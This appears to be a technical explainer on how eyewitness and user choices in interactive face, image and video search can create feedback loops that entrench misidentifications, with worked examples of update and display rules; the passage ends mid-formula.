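# How people's choices can entrench errors in interactive AI search and identification

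## What a selection feedback loop is

A selection feedback loop is a cycle in which a person's choice among search results shapes the next results, which in turn shape the person's next choice. It occurs in interactive search and identification systems, which show people a few faces, pictures or documents at a time. The cycle usually helps, but if an early choice is wrong, it can end in lock-in, where each round reinforces the mistake and the search no longer recovers the right answer.

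In an invented example, a shop worker sees a robber's face for a few seconds. Two days later, a detective seats her in front of a program connected to 60,000 police photographs. The robber has no police record, so his photograph is not among them. The program shows six faces, and the detective asks which is closest to the man she saw. She picks the fourth because the eyebrows are roughly right. The program then shows six more faces that resemble that one, and she picks the best match again. By the fourth round, all six faces look much alike, and one is so close to the man she remembers that she says she is sure. After watching her choose the same kind of face four times in a row, the detective is sure too. The program also rates her last choice as highly similar to her earlier ones.

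Four choices and a similarity figure look like five pieces of evidence. They all come from one glance at a pair of eyebrows.

### Display, choice and update

Any system of this kind has three parts. The display is the set of items on the screen, and the display rule is how the system picks them. The choice is whatever the person does with the display, such as clicking the closest face or marking a document as relevant. The update is the change the system then makes to the search.

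Ferecatu and Geman (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Image Category Search from a Mental Picture*, divided their image-search program in much the same way. The first screen is a random sample. The user picks the image closest to what she has in mind, and the program revises, for every image in the database, the probability that it belongs to the category she wants. This requires an answer model, which is an assumption about how likely a person is to make each choice, given what they are looking for. Without one, the program can't interpret a click. Picking the fourth image could mean that it is very close to what the user has in mind, or only that it is the least bad of six. The first screen and the user's answers together determine every later screen, so an accident at the start continues to affect the calculation.

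Information retrieval specialists call the user's judgements relevance feedback. *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing* (Claydon, Connor and Dearle, 2026) describes the classic form, in which users label or score each result for relevance. The system then builds a new query closer to the relevant items and farther from the others, searches again, and asks for new judgements.

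"Nearer" is meant literally here. The software turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items have embeddings that lie close together. A similarity score measures how close two embeddings are. One common score, cosine similarity, compares their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge.

An ordinary face-recognition search starts with a photograph, called the probe, which is often a frame from a security camera. The software compares the probe with a gallery of known faces and ranks the most similar ones in a candidate list for a person to review. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a slide presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two ways of running such a search. In the first, the system's owner sets a threshold, and the search returns only candidates who score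 above it, which sometimes means none. In the second, which Grother calls investigation, the threshold is zero and the reviewer gets a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. His sample list has eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016, and a threshold of 3.0 would have left only one of them.

A list without a threshold is therefore always full, even when the search is target-absent, meaning the right person is not in the collection. As Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, every candidate is then a false identification. An investigator working from surveillance footage cannot know beforehand whether the right person is in the collection. The shop worker was in that position from her first screen. She also started with only a memory and no probe. After round one, a photograph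 of the wrong man gave the program something like a probe.

Witness procedures have a vocabulary of their own. In a lineup, a witness sees one suspect, the person whom police think may be guilty, among several fillers, whom police know to be innocent. A lineup is target-absent when the suspect is innocent. Choosing a filler is an error, but a fairly harmless one, as *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* explains, because nobody will arrest the filler. Choosing an innocent suspect is dangerous, since it adds to suspicions that police already hold. (Testers of face recognition use "filler" differently. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) applies it to some 180,000 custody photographs that made a test gallery larger.)

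### Two routes by which an error persists

A wrong first choice can persist through its effect on the system or its effect on the person. Operators need to know which is happening, because improving the rule for what the system displays won't correct a witness's memory that has already changed.

In the machine route, the choice changes what the system shows. *The Mug Shot Search*, an early study of searching police photographs from memory, describes this in a program named Photobook. Each time the user picked a face, Photobook sorted its whole collection by closeness to that face. This is hill climbing, a method that keeps moving to a better nearby option until there is none, with no way to tell whether a better one exists farther away. A Photobook user could likewise get stuck cycling through the same faces without making progress.

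The slope is also unreliable because people and software measure resemblance differently. The shop worker chose number four for his eyebrows, but the program received only her click. It searched for faces like the whole of number four, including a broad nose that the robber did not have, so the second screen was full of broad noses. This can happen to a good witness too, since someone with a perfect memory of the robber would have seen the same six faces.

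In the human route, the choice changes the person who makes it, which can happen even with a box of paper photographs. The witness's memory may change first. Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) argue in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* that presenting a lineup leaves a trace of its faces in memory, so the suspect's face produces a stronger memory signal at a later test even if he is innocent. In the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*, Wixted said that once a memory is contaminated, "there is no way to decontaminate it." Witnesses also tend to choose a face they chose before, a tendency psychologists call the commitment effect.

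Her standard of comparison can also shift. By the third round, the shop worker may be comparing each new face mainly with number four, which she studied at leisure, and hardly at all with the man she saw for a few seconds. Her confidence can rise for the wrong reason, because the last face feels familiar and she may be unable to tell whether she knows it from the shop or from the screen.

### Why the combination is worse

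If only one of these routes operates, the witness can still correct the error. A witness whose memory is intact can look at six broad noses, object that the search has gone wrong, and restart it if the program allows. If her memory has drifted but she keeps seeing a varied set of faces, she may still come across the robber and realise her mistake. When both routes operate, the display shows faces that fit the mistake while her memory shifts towards those faces, so she has less reason to object and is less likely to see a face that would give her one.

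The second choice is then no longer independent of the first. If two witnesses who have never spoken pick the same man from separate lineups, police have stronger evidence than one witness could give them, because the second witness could easily have picked someone else. The shop worker's third choice doesn't add evidence in this way. All six faces on the screen resembled number four, so the detective would have thought she was choosing the same man again whichever face she clicked.

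Ferecatu and Geman's program assumes that, given what the user is looking for, her answer in each round depends on earlier rounds only through the current display. The machine route can satisfy this assumption, because the program records what it displayed and a good answer model can allow for the fact that six similar faces offer little real choice. The human route violates it. If seeing number four has altered what she remembers, her first choice influences her third in a way the calculation leaves out, and the program treats a repeat of the first answer as new information. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for someone hunting for pictures of old bridges, one of Ferecatu and Geman's own examples, but it is much harder to defend for a witness who saw a stranger once.

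### What is not a loop

Many identification errors involve no feedback loop. If the shop worker had seen only one screen and picked number four, she would have made a single biased choice. It might have done great harm, but the procedure would not have compounded the error. Similarly, if face-recognition software ranks the wrong man first and a detective believes the result, that is a one-time algorithmic error.

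*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) draws on engineering to distinguish open-loop from closed-loop systems. In an open-loop system, the output of one component may become the input of the next, but it never returns to an earlier one. In a closed-loop system, the output returns as an input to an earlier component. A practical way to check for a closed loop is therefore to ask whether round two would have looked different if the person had chosen differently in round one.

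The check gives a less obvious answer for the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) lists her case among several. A search with a frame of surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. Police put another old picture of her, from a driver's licence, into a six-photograph lineup, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, which the victim's description did not mention, and the case was dismissed. In the paper's account, this was a chain, in which the software's match led to the lineup and the victim's choice led to the arrest. It would have become a loop if police had started a new search from the photograph the victim chose, or had shown her Woodruff's face again in a second procedure. Chains still deserve some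 of the same suspicion as loops. The victim's choice agreed with the software's match, but the match was the reason Woodruff was in the lineup.

Some feedback loops work slowly, through retraining. Pagan and colleagues describe systems whose decisions determine which data their developers can later use to retrain them. A hiring algorithm, for example, learns about the skills of only the people the employer hired. A search engine retrained on its users' selections has a similar loop, which runs over months and across many users, even if each user sees only one screen of results.

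### Where these systems are used, and why anyone iterates

Suspect search is the clearest example. *Usable and Fast Interactive Mental Face Reconstruction* (Strohm, Bâce and Bulling, 2023) describes a system much like the one in the invented session, except that it reconstructs a remembered face instead of finding a photograph. In each round, the user ranks six faces by their similarity to the remembered one. In *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a generative model draws a face from a blurred image, a rough sketch and a description, and the program displays it beside the closest match in a police database. The witness can accept the result, keep it and edit further, or undo the round.

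In face-recognition review, the person choosing is an officer or examiner who works through a candidate list. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces in its evaluation and noted that more than one officer typically judges them. A loop forms if someone uses a reviewer's pick as the probe for another search, or if a later reviewer starts from an earlier reviewer's conclusion.

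Image and video retrieval uses the same cycle with lower stakes. *GenIR* (2025) deals with users who want to find a particular picture they have seen but can only describe it in words, round after round. In *From A Glance to "Gotcha"*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) consider a witness searching a large store of security footage for one person. In document review, the reader marks texts as relevant or irrelevant and the software reorders the rest. A reader who misjudges the first few documents can steer the search away from the relevant ones, but can go back and reread them, unlike a witness relying on the memory of a face.

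Working in rounds suits witnesses because people are generally better at recognising a whole face than at recalling single features of it, as Astad, Safayeni and Raymond (1995) note in *An Experimental Study of a Gestalt Based Database for Mug Shots*. Most witnesses therefore can't recall enough to answer a question about the width of a nose. Ferecatu and Geman say of their user that "he will know it when he sees it". Comparing faces is also easier than describing them. A witness looking at a face on the screen can say that the man had darker hair. Yang and colleagues also worry that putting a face into words may alter the memory of it.

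*The Mug Shot Search* warns that looking through the whole album also carries a risk, because a witness's mental image can degrade or become confused after a great many faces. It therefore aims to keep the number of pictures viewed low. By that measure, a search that reaches the right man in a few screens protects memory better than an exhaustive one, even if it risks steering the witness.

Such a search often does find the culprit. *Using Similarity Judgments To Conduct a Mugshot Album Search* (Levi, Jungman and colleagues, 1995) tested a system in which each photograph that a witness picked as similar moved every photograph like it up the queue. The target usually moved up too, and most of the mock witnesses reached it after viewing far fewer pictures than an album would have required. This benefit depends on the target being in the album. Because the robber was missing, the shop worker's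 choices could only move up men who looked like him or like number four.

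## Turning a person's choice into a search update

When the shop worker clicks on number four, the program changes its search using an update rule that its designer chose. Most systems either move the query towards the chosen face, raise or lower the probability of every photograph in the collection, or delete the photographs that don't fit the answer. All three rules work well after a good choice, but they differ in how much damage a bad choice does and whether a later choice can undo it.

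### Moving the query

Rocchio's rule, named after the researcher who proposed it for text retrieval in the 1960s, builds the next query by adding and subtracting embeddings:

new query = a × old query + b × average of the relevant items − c × average of the irrelevant items

The designer sets the weights a, b and c. A large b makes the search follow the user's choices closely, and a large a keeps it near its starting point.

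An example in Salton and Buckley (1990), *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, shows how far one click can move a search. Each query or document is a pair of weights on the words "retrieval" and "information". The user's query is (0.7, 0.3), one document on information science is (0.2, 0.8), and another on retrieval systems is (0.9, 0.1). To score a document, the program multiplies its weights by the matching query weights and adds the results. The retrieval document starts ahead, 0.66 to 0.38. If the user marks the information-science document as relevant, with a and b both at one half and c at zero, the query becomes (0.45, 0.55) and that document leads 0.53 to 0.46. A second click on the same document widens its lead to 0.61 against 0.36.

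If the first click was a mistake, the user can't easily notice, because the update rule almost guarantees results that seem to confirm it. Salton and Buckley point out that a relevant item used for feedback will necessarily come back in the next search, usually at a much better rank, because the new query is built to resemble it. So before measuring whether feedback had helped, they removed every document the user had already seen. Seeing an old document return to the top does little harm in a document search, but a witness who sees his earlier choice return at rank one may think the program has found the right person.

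The starting query's share of the search also shrinks with each update. When a is one half, the starting query makes up half of the updated query after one round, a quarter after two, and about 6% after four. The designer can keep its share fixed by rebuilding the query each round from the original and all the choices so far. Salton and Buckley report that experience favours keeping the original terms. This doesn't help the shop worker much, because she started without a query.

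Subtracting the unchosen results can also cause errors. By picking one face out of six, she indicated only that the other five were less close. If the program treats them as irrelevant, it pushes the query away from all of them, and one could be a poor photograph of the man she wants. Setting c to zero avoids this. Salton and Buckley compared twelve feedback methods on six collections of 1,033 to 12,684 documents. They tried several settings, including that one, and a variant that subtracts only the highest-ranked irrelevant document. They warned that a badly conceived change to the query can easily make results worse.

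Rocchio's rule also doesn't record how sure the person is. The query is a single point, and it moves just as far after a hesitant choice ("the fourth, I suppose") as after a confident one ("that's him"). In pseudo-relevance feedback, which Claydon and colleagues describe, the program treats its own top results as relevant and searches again without asking the person. A bad first ranking can then move the query away from the target.

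### Reweighting every candidate

A Bayesian program keeps a probability for each candidate instead of a single query. PicHunter, an image-search program that Ingemar Cox and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the classic example. After every answer, it applies Bayes' rule to each picture in the collection:

new probability of i ∝ old probability of i × chance of this answer if i were the target

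The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. The last term comes from the answer model.

Ma and Ngo (2025), in *Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search*, write out a version of PicHunter's answer model for a user who sees two items and picks the one closer to the target:

chance of the answer if i were the target = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / ρ))

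The gap is candidate i's similarity to the chosen item minus its similarity to the rejected one. The constant ρ sets how much a small gap counts. With ρ at 0.05, the paper's setting, a candidate equally similar to both items gets 0.5. A candidate closer to the chosen item by 0.1 gets 0.88, and one closer to the rejected item by 0.1 gets 0.12. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so these gaps are small, but after a single click the candidate closer to the chosen item scores about seven times as high as the one closer to the rejected item.

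This rule handles a mistake better than Rocchio's does, because the right candidate loses probability but is never eliminated. Recovery can still be slow. If four answers in a row favour the wrong candidate by 0.88 to 0.12, the right one falls behind by about 3,000 to 1, and the user must give four equally clear answers in the other direction before the two are equally likely. She can give those answers only if the display rule keeps showing her faces that allow them. Ma and Ngo report a similar problem with PicHunter, which they found highly sensitive to inconsistent answers even though it never rules anything out.

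Because a PicHunter-style program's probabilities add up to one, it must divide all of the probability among the candidates, even when the target is absent and every candidate is wrong.

### Deleting candidates

The harshest update keeps only those candidates that would have produced the answer the user gave. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studies this for yes-or-no questions. In each round, the program asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, and then applies the rule

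new candidate set = {h in the old set : h's answer to the question = the answer received}

If every question splits the set in half, sixteen questions are enough to find one photograph among 60,000. But a single wrong answer removes the target for good, and later answers, however accurate, can only narrow down the wrong candidates. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the target survives all sixteen rounds less than one time in five. Even at 5%, it survives less than half the time. The operator sees the pool shrink towards a single man whether or not the target is still in it.

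Nowak also gives a softer version, in which the program multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 − β if the candidate agrees with the answer and by β if it disagrees, where β is between zero and one half. With β at 0.3, the multipliers are 0.7 and 0.3, so this is reweighting again. As β shrinks to zero, the update becomes deletion, so a designer who deletes candidates is in effect assuming that the user never makes a mistake.

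Programs that mostly reweight images may also delete some. Ferecatu and Geman group their images into clusters of eight lookalikes, and after each round the program drops the whole cluster around the image the user picked. They estimate the chance of discarding a wanted image at about 1.3% per round, treating the cluster as a random sample of the collection, and argue that the true figure should be lower because the picked image wasn't a match. For their purpose, the risk is small and the loss is minor, since each category has about a hundred members. I would worry more about a search for one man. The user picks an image because it looks like the target, so the target is more likely than a random photograph to be in the same cluster.

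### What real users' clicks are worth

Twelve people tried Ferecatu and Geman's program on two collections, one of 60,000 stock photographs and one of 20,000 images of art. The researchers picked ten categories in each, such as waterfalls or medieval castles. A user studied a summary of a category and then had to search from memory, choosing the closest of eight images in each round until a member of the category appeared. The program kept a separate yes-or-no probability for every image, starting at 0.5, because nobody could track every possible set of a hundred images. Its answer model gives the chance of picking image i from the display, if image k belongs to the category, as

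φ(distance from i to k) / sum of φ(distance from j to k) over all displayed images j

Here φ decreases with distance and then flattens out, because people have no real preference between two images that are both far from what they want.

The researchers fitted φ to human choices, and one of their tests showed that clicks are noisy even in good conditions. They displayed one image that was almost identical to a member of the category, by the software's measure, along with seven that were far away. In 560 trials with fourteen users, people picked the near-identical image 385 times, or 69%. In ordinary sessions, users picked the image closest by the software's measure only 27% of the time in the stock collection and about 19% in the art collection, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

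That was still enough to search with. Real users needed an average of 8.1 rounds for the stock photographs and 7.2 for the art. A simulated ideal user, who always picked the image the software rated closest, needed 5.4 and 5.1, and a simulated user who clicked at random needed 72.2 and 29.1. Something similar seems to hold for faces. *On the Perception Analysis of User Feedback for Interactive Face Retrieval* (2020) compared people's choices of the closest face with several machine measures of similarity. The level of agreement was stable across features, database sizes and demographic groups, and it was enough to speed up simulated searches.

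Weak answers can produce a good search when combined because their errors tend to point in different directions and cancel out. Errors that always point the same way don't cancel, and these averages provide little evidence of how well a search would perform with them.

After seven rounds of an efficient search for space scenes, 65 of the roughly 100 wanted images ranked among the thousand most probable. In a search for lions, only 28 ranked that high after fifteen rounds, partly because the software had trouble telling lions from tigers and other animals. Some searches began so badly that the probability became concentrated in a part of the collection that held nothing the user wanted. These users asked for a way to reject every image on the screen, so Ferecatu and Geman added a "no preference" button. It made searches longer on average. People overused it, and even a reluctant choice of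 the least bad image turned out to provide more information than a refusal.

This is a good reason to leave the button out of a program for finding pictures of waterfalls, but a weaker one for leaving it out of a program for witnesses, because every search in the test included a target. When the person a witness saw may be absent, refusing to choose might be the most accurate answer the witness can give, and the average search time for targets that are present can't measure the value of that answer.

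The program also relies on users to recognise the target when it appears. *Image Retrieval with a Bayesian Model of Relevance Feedback* (2016) reports a test in which fifteen people did four searches each, with the target image on display the whole time. Some kept searching after the program had shown them the target, and others stopped at an image that only resembled it. A user who passes over the target and clicks on another image gives the program evidence against the image she wants.

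### The independence assumption

Bayes' rule allows the program to multiply one round's evidence by the next only if it uses the right chance for each answer, given everything that came before. Written out, Ferecatu and Geman's simplifying assumption is

chance of the answer, given that k is wanted and all earlier rounds = chance of the answer, given that k is wanted and the current display

Some earlier work assumed that all of a user's answers were independent once the target was fixed. Ferecatu and Geman call that unreasonable, because the first answer helps to decide the second display. Their version of the assumption allows for this dependence, but not for the commitment effect.

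Later systems have modelled users' answers in more detail but kept the independence assumption. *Query-free Clothing Retrieval via Implicit Relevance Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for finding a garment that the user has seen but can't photograph. As it searches, the program tries to work out which feature the user cares about, such as colour or button shape. It treats each answer as independent of the earlier ones, given the target and that feature. In 926 sessions with real users, it succeeded 80% of the time, against 72% for an older method with one fixed set of features and 75% for a method that simply combined several features.

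Those figures, however, count a session as a success if the program displayed the exact target or if the user pressed a "find it" button for a garment that was close enough. If only exact targets count, the new program succeeded in 62% of sessions, the fixed method in 57% and the simple combination in 65%. The new program's lead over the simple combination therefore came entirely from users who accepted a substitute. A shopper may be happy with a similar shirt, but accepting a similar man in a police search would be a misidentification.

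How much it helps to repeat a question depends on whether the answers are independent. Nowak considers asking each question several times and taking a majority vote. If the user is right more often than not and each answer is independent, enough repeats make the vote as reliable as desired. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study the opposite case, where a comparison between two items may be wrong and repeating it always gives the same answer. No method can reliably sort the items perfectly under these conditions. Even the best guarantee leaves some items out of place by a distance that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

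Their algorithm achieves even that only because errors on different pairs are independent, so a new comparison can make up for an old mistake. This is a reason for someone running a search to ask a different question instead of repeating the same one. A witness's errors may not be independent, as the model assumes they are. If number four has altered the shop worker's memory of the robber, the mistake will also affect her comparisons between faces she has never seen before.

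### One choice counted four times

Suppose the program has narrowed the search to two faces, A, the robber, and B, a man who looks like him, and assigns them equal probability. In each round, it shows one face that resembles A and one that resembles B. The answer model gives the witness's choice a probability of 0.7 if B is the target and 0.3 if A is. With the settings from PicHunter's formula above, a similarity gap of about 0.04 would produce those probabilities.

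She picks the face like B. The program now gives B 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%, which is a fair reading of one uncertain choice. She then makes the same choice three more times, only because she made it before. The program multiplies all four answers together:

0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.2401 / 0.2482 ≈ 97%

That would be right if the choices came from four independent witnesses, but the last three would have been the same whether the robber was A or B, so the evidence still supports only 70%. The program has turned one hesitant pick into near certainty, and the error isn't visible in its record of clicks.

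One simple fix is to discount each repeat by raising its chances to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 counts the repeat in full, and a power of 0 ignores it. At 0.25, the chances of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.91 and 0.74, so each repeat favours B only slightly. Three repeats together count as three quarters of a choice, and B ends at about 81%.

| Choices for B so far | Repeats counted in full | Repeats at power 0.25 | Repeats ignored |
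|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 81% | 70% |

The discounted figure is still too high for this witness, because her repeats carry no information. The power of 0.25 suits a witness who copies her earlier choice only some of the time. Suppose she picks whatever matches that choice in a fraction r of later rounds and looks afresh in the rest. The chance of a repeat is then r + 0.7(1 − r) if B is the target and r + 0.3(1 − r) if A is. When r is about 0.58, a repeat favours B by the same ratio as it does at power 0.25. A designer who uses 0.25 therefore assumes that the witness is just matching her earlier choice in a little under 60% of later rounds. Experiments are needed to find the right value for real witnesses, which probably varies with the person and with how long she saw the face.

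If the witness now picks the face like A, she can't be repeating her earlier choice automatically, so the program should give this answer full weight. If the program has discounted her repeated choices, B's probability then drops from 81% to 65%. Without that discount, it drops only from 97% to 93%, so the one answer that contained new information has little effect. The program should discount only answers that agree with her earlier choices, because discounting every later answer would also weaken this correction.

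Discounting slows the search if the choices really are independent. A program that uses a power of 0.25 then needs twelve repeats to reach the 97% it could have justified after three, so the witness has to look at many more faces. A fixed power also doesn't stop the confidence from rising, since twelve repeats that add no new information would still take B to 97%. A designer can set a ceiling by shrinking the power each time, to 0.25, then 0.0625 and so on, which keeps B from passing 76% however often the witness repeats her choice.

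### Several embeddings and a confidence weight

Ma and Ngo address a different fault in the answer model. The user and the software may not mean the same thing by "similar". In their system, the user searches for one particular video clip among about 1.4 million, starting with a short written description. The program then shows five pairs of clips per round, for up to seven rounds, and the user picks the clip in each pair that is closer to the target. Choosing within pairs is easier than PicHunter's original task of choosing the best few from a larger set. By the paper's count, picking four clips out of eight can take 22 comparisons, while judging four pairs takes four.

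The program measures similarity with three separate embeddings, on the theory that a person may agree with one of them even when she disagrees with the others. For every answer, a trained model looks at the description, the current top results and the earlier answers, and gives each embedding a confidence score, c, for how well it explains the choice. The score goes into the update:

1 / (1 + exp(−c × gap / ρ))

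The answer has its full effect at c = 1 and no effect at c = 0, where every candidate gets 0.5. In between, c works much like the discount in the last example. For two candidates with equal and opposite gaps, it raises the ratio between them to the power c, so 0.7 against 0.3 at c = 0.25 gives exactly the same small push towards B as in that example.

The program adds the results from the five pairs and the three embeddings within a round, and multiplies only from one round to the next. This also limits double counting, though the paper doesn't present it that way. If five pairs each favour B by 0.7 to 0.3, adding them keeps the ratio at 7 to 3, but multiplying them raises it to 69 to 1. The program has no similar safeguard against a user repeating herself across rounds.

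The researchers tested the program on 20,000 target clips, 4,000 from each of five bands based on where the written description had first ranked them. The nearest band covered ranks 11 to 50, and the farthest covered ranks 1,001 to 5,000. They measured recall at rank one, the share of searches in which the target reached the top of the list. After seven rounds, it was 0.55 for the new program and 0.49 for PicHunter, which gave all three embeddings equal weight. A version that picked embeddings at random reached 0.23. The new program beat PicHunter in every round and every band, and brought more than 40% of targets in the farthest band to the top.

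A simulated user, rather than a person, made the choices in those 20,000 searches. It knew the target, measured each pair with the same three embeddings as the program, and went with the majority. It therefore always agreed with at least two of the program's three measures, whereas Ferecatu and Geman's real users picked the option the software favoured only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. The simulated user also could not misremember the target or feel bound by an earlier choice. For training data, the researchers kept only simulated searches that had reached the target within seven rounds, so the confidence model could not learn what a search looks like when it is stuck on the wrong answer. The model's gain is good evidence that a program can cope with disagreement about similarity, but almost no evidence about witnesses who repeat their earlier choices.

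The paper also shows that a correct choice can raise the rank of wrong candidates. In one search for a man walking down a street with a backpack, the user picked a clip of a man with a similar backpack and a dark coat. The target rose from rank 244 to rank 62. Several clips that matched little besides the backpack or the coat also rose, including one of a woman with a backpack standing in snow and one of a man riding a bicycle.

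To keep such clips out, Ma and Ngo tried pruning, in which the program discards every clip that initially ranked below 5,000 for the written description. This helped more than the confidence scores had.

| Recall at rank one after seven rounds | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| PicHunter | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Ma and Ngo's program | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With pruning, the old method comes within two points of the new one, so discarding more than 99% of the collection is enough to get most of the improvement from 0.49 to 0.64. But all 20,000 targets started within the top 5,000, so pruning could remove only wrong clips, and the test could not measure the harm of losing a target. In real use, a witness who gets the hair colour wrong in her first description could put the right man at rank 6,000. The program would delete him before she made her first choice, and no later answer could bring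 him back. Before adopting a cut-off, an operator needs to know how often real descriptions leave the target below it. If nobody has measured that, giving low-ranked candidates a small probability is safer than deleting them, because later answers can still raise it.

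## Deciding what to show next and when to stop

After each update, the program chooses what to show on the next screen. The rule it uses matters as much as the update, because a person can correct a mistake only if the screen includes an option that lets her do so.

### Showing the most probable items

The obvious rule is to show whatever has the highest probability. *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes a first version of PicHunter that used this rule, displaying four images at a time from a collection of 4,522. In one search, the user clicked on an aircraft in the sky, and the next three screens showed only aircraft in the sky. The collection also had pictures of eagles in flight, with very similar colours and shapes, but none appeared for some time. Someone looking for an eagle would probably have made the same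 clicks and then had to look through the aircraft first.

The eagles don't appear on the next screen because similar images get similar probabilities. Clicking on one aircraft raises the probabilities of all the others, so near-duplicates fill all four places. Whichever one the user picks, the aircraft become more probable again. The same process fills the shop worker's screens with broad noses.

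Cox and colleagues point out that this behaviour made the program look clever, because a run of aircraft makes the search seem to have understood the request. They recognised the fault only when they measured how long people took to reach one particular image. One of the designers found all 20 of his targets, with a median search of 22 screens. A programmer from outside the project found 19 out of 24, with a median of 65 screens, and eight secretaries found 6 out of 11. One secretary, who was looking for a flamingo, chose images with curves like the bird's neck, but the software didn't measure curves. The target stayed on the screen throughout, so nobody failed because they forgot it.

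### Asking the most informative question

A better rule is to choose the screen whose answer should reduce the program's uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when every candidate is equally likely. Eight equally likely faces have an entropy of 3 bits, because three correct yes-or-no answers, each halving the set, would find the right one.

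The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages over all of them:

expected reduction = H now − Σ (chance of answer a × H after answer a)

If a screen divides the eight faces into two groups of four, the user's answer provides one bit of information if she never makes a mistake, but only about 0.12 bits if she is right 70% of the time. A search through 60,000 photographs starts with 15.9 bits of uncertainty. Removing all of it takes about 134 comparisons at 70% accuracy, compared with sixteen if she never makes a mistake. A comparison between two nearly identical faces provides no information, because she is equally likely to pick either one whoever the target is.

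No program can check every possible screen, since there are more than 10³³ ways to choose eight photographs from 60,000. Ferecatu and Geman therefore simplify the problem by imagining an ideal user who has one image in mind and always picks the displayed image that the software rates closest to it. The best screen for that user makes all eight answers equally likely. To build it, the program starts with the most probable image and gathers its neighbours until the group holds an eighth of the total probability. It forms each later group the same way, starting from the most probable image left over. It then shows one image from each group, so a small cluster of near-duplicates gets one place on the screen instead of eight.

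When a user is inconsistent, it isn't enough to choose what to show next by looking for equally likely answers, because two nearly identical options also produce them. A program with a realistic answer model has to subtract the part of the answer's unpredictability that comes from the user's inconsistency.

The shortcut can also fail to prevent lock-in because it allocates the eight places in proportion to probability. If a wrong cluster has 90% of the probability, about seven of the eight images will come from it. When the program has already counted one hesitant choice four times, this rule shows much the same faces as the simpler one.

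Still, choosing the most informative images is usually the better rule. Ferecatu and Geman say that showing the most probable images is far less effective at reducing average search time. *An Optimized Interaction Strategy for Bayesian Relevance Feedback* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 1998) reports simulations of a new display strategy for PicHunter. As the collection grew, the amount of feedback needed rose more slowly with this strategy than with a simple search by example. *Psychophysical experiments on the PicHunter image retrieval system* (Papathomas, Cox and colleagues, 2001) then tested an entropy-based display on people and confirmed the earlier simulations. However, the user has to compare images that may look nothing like her target. Ferecatu and Geman's users took noticeably longer over such screens and found them annoying.

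### Variety and fresh starts

Both of these rules rely on the program's probabilities. An operator who suspects that the probabilities are wrong can reserve some places for items chosen without using them. If two of the shop worker's six places go to random faces, working through the 60 most probable candidates takes fifteen screens instead of ten. A random photograph out of 60,000 will almost never show the robber, but it might show a narrower nose than the other five faces, and clicking on it would shift the search toward narrower noses. Picking faces from different parts of the collection provides such a face more reliably than picking at random, which can produce two more broad noses.

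*Image Retrieval with a Bayesian Model of Relevance Feedback* describes a way to adjust how varied the displayed images are. For each place on the screen, the program draws a random set of probabilities consistent with what it has learned so far and shows the image with the highest probability in that draw. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the draws vary. The paper attributes a large improvement over its main competitors to this kind of exploration, which they lacked.

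A restart goes further and throws away all the answers. *The Mug Shot Search* has a calculation that shows what this costs. If a program displays N random faces from a collection of D and the user picks the closest, sorting the collection by similarity to her pick should put the target at about position D / (N + 1). She therefore has to look at this many faces in total:

N + D / (N + 1)

With 4,500 faces, the witness views the fewest in total, about 134, when the first display has 67. Looking through the collection in order would take 2,250 views on average. The calculation assumes that she and the software agree perfectly about similarity, but the picks of the eleven people in the study were much less useful than perfect agreement would make them. Even so, it suggests that a proper restart means showing a witness dozens of new faces.

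The same study suggests a less demanding alternative. Each person picked five faces out of 100 and ranked them, and the researchers later worked out how various searches from those picks would have gone. Searching outward from several picks in turn worked better than following only the favourite. If the search from the first pick fails, the program can continue from the second or third.

Restarting the search clears the program's record but not the witness's memory. If the shop worker restarts after studying number four for several minutes, she may steer the new search back to him, and the detective could mistake the repeated result for confirmation. Restarting is most useful early on, before one face has become familiar.

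### ReCoVR and the stalled search

A program can also check its own results for signs that the search has stopped making progress. *ReCoVR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for video search. The user starts with a reference clip, such as a city at night, and a short instruction, such as "switch to daylight". The program shows its top result, and the user replies in her own words.

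A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, turns each reply into two queries. One describes the target and goes to an ordinary text search. The other describes a change to the clip on screen and goes to a search that combines the clip with the text. The model also keeps a list of what the user has asked for and ruled out, and uses it when writing later queries.

The check for stalling is a simple rule about ranks. If the user rejects the top clip, the program moves it down to eleventh place in both new lists. If she doesn't reject it but the same clip has come top twice running, it goes down to fourth. The program never deletes the clip, so it can rise again later. Finally, the program merges the lists from up to five recent turns by giving each clip a score:

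score = Σ weight of the turn / (60 + rank in the list)

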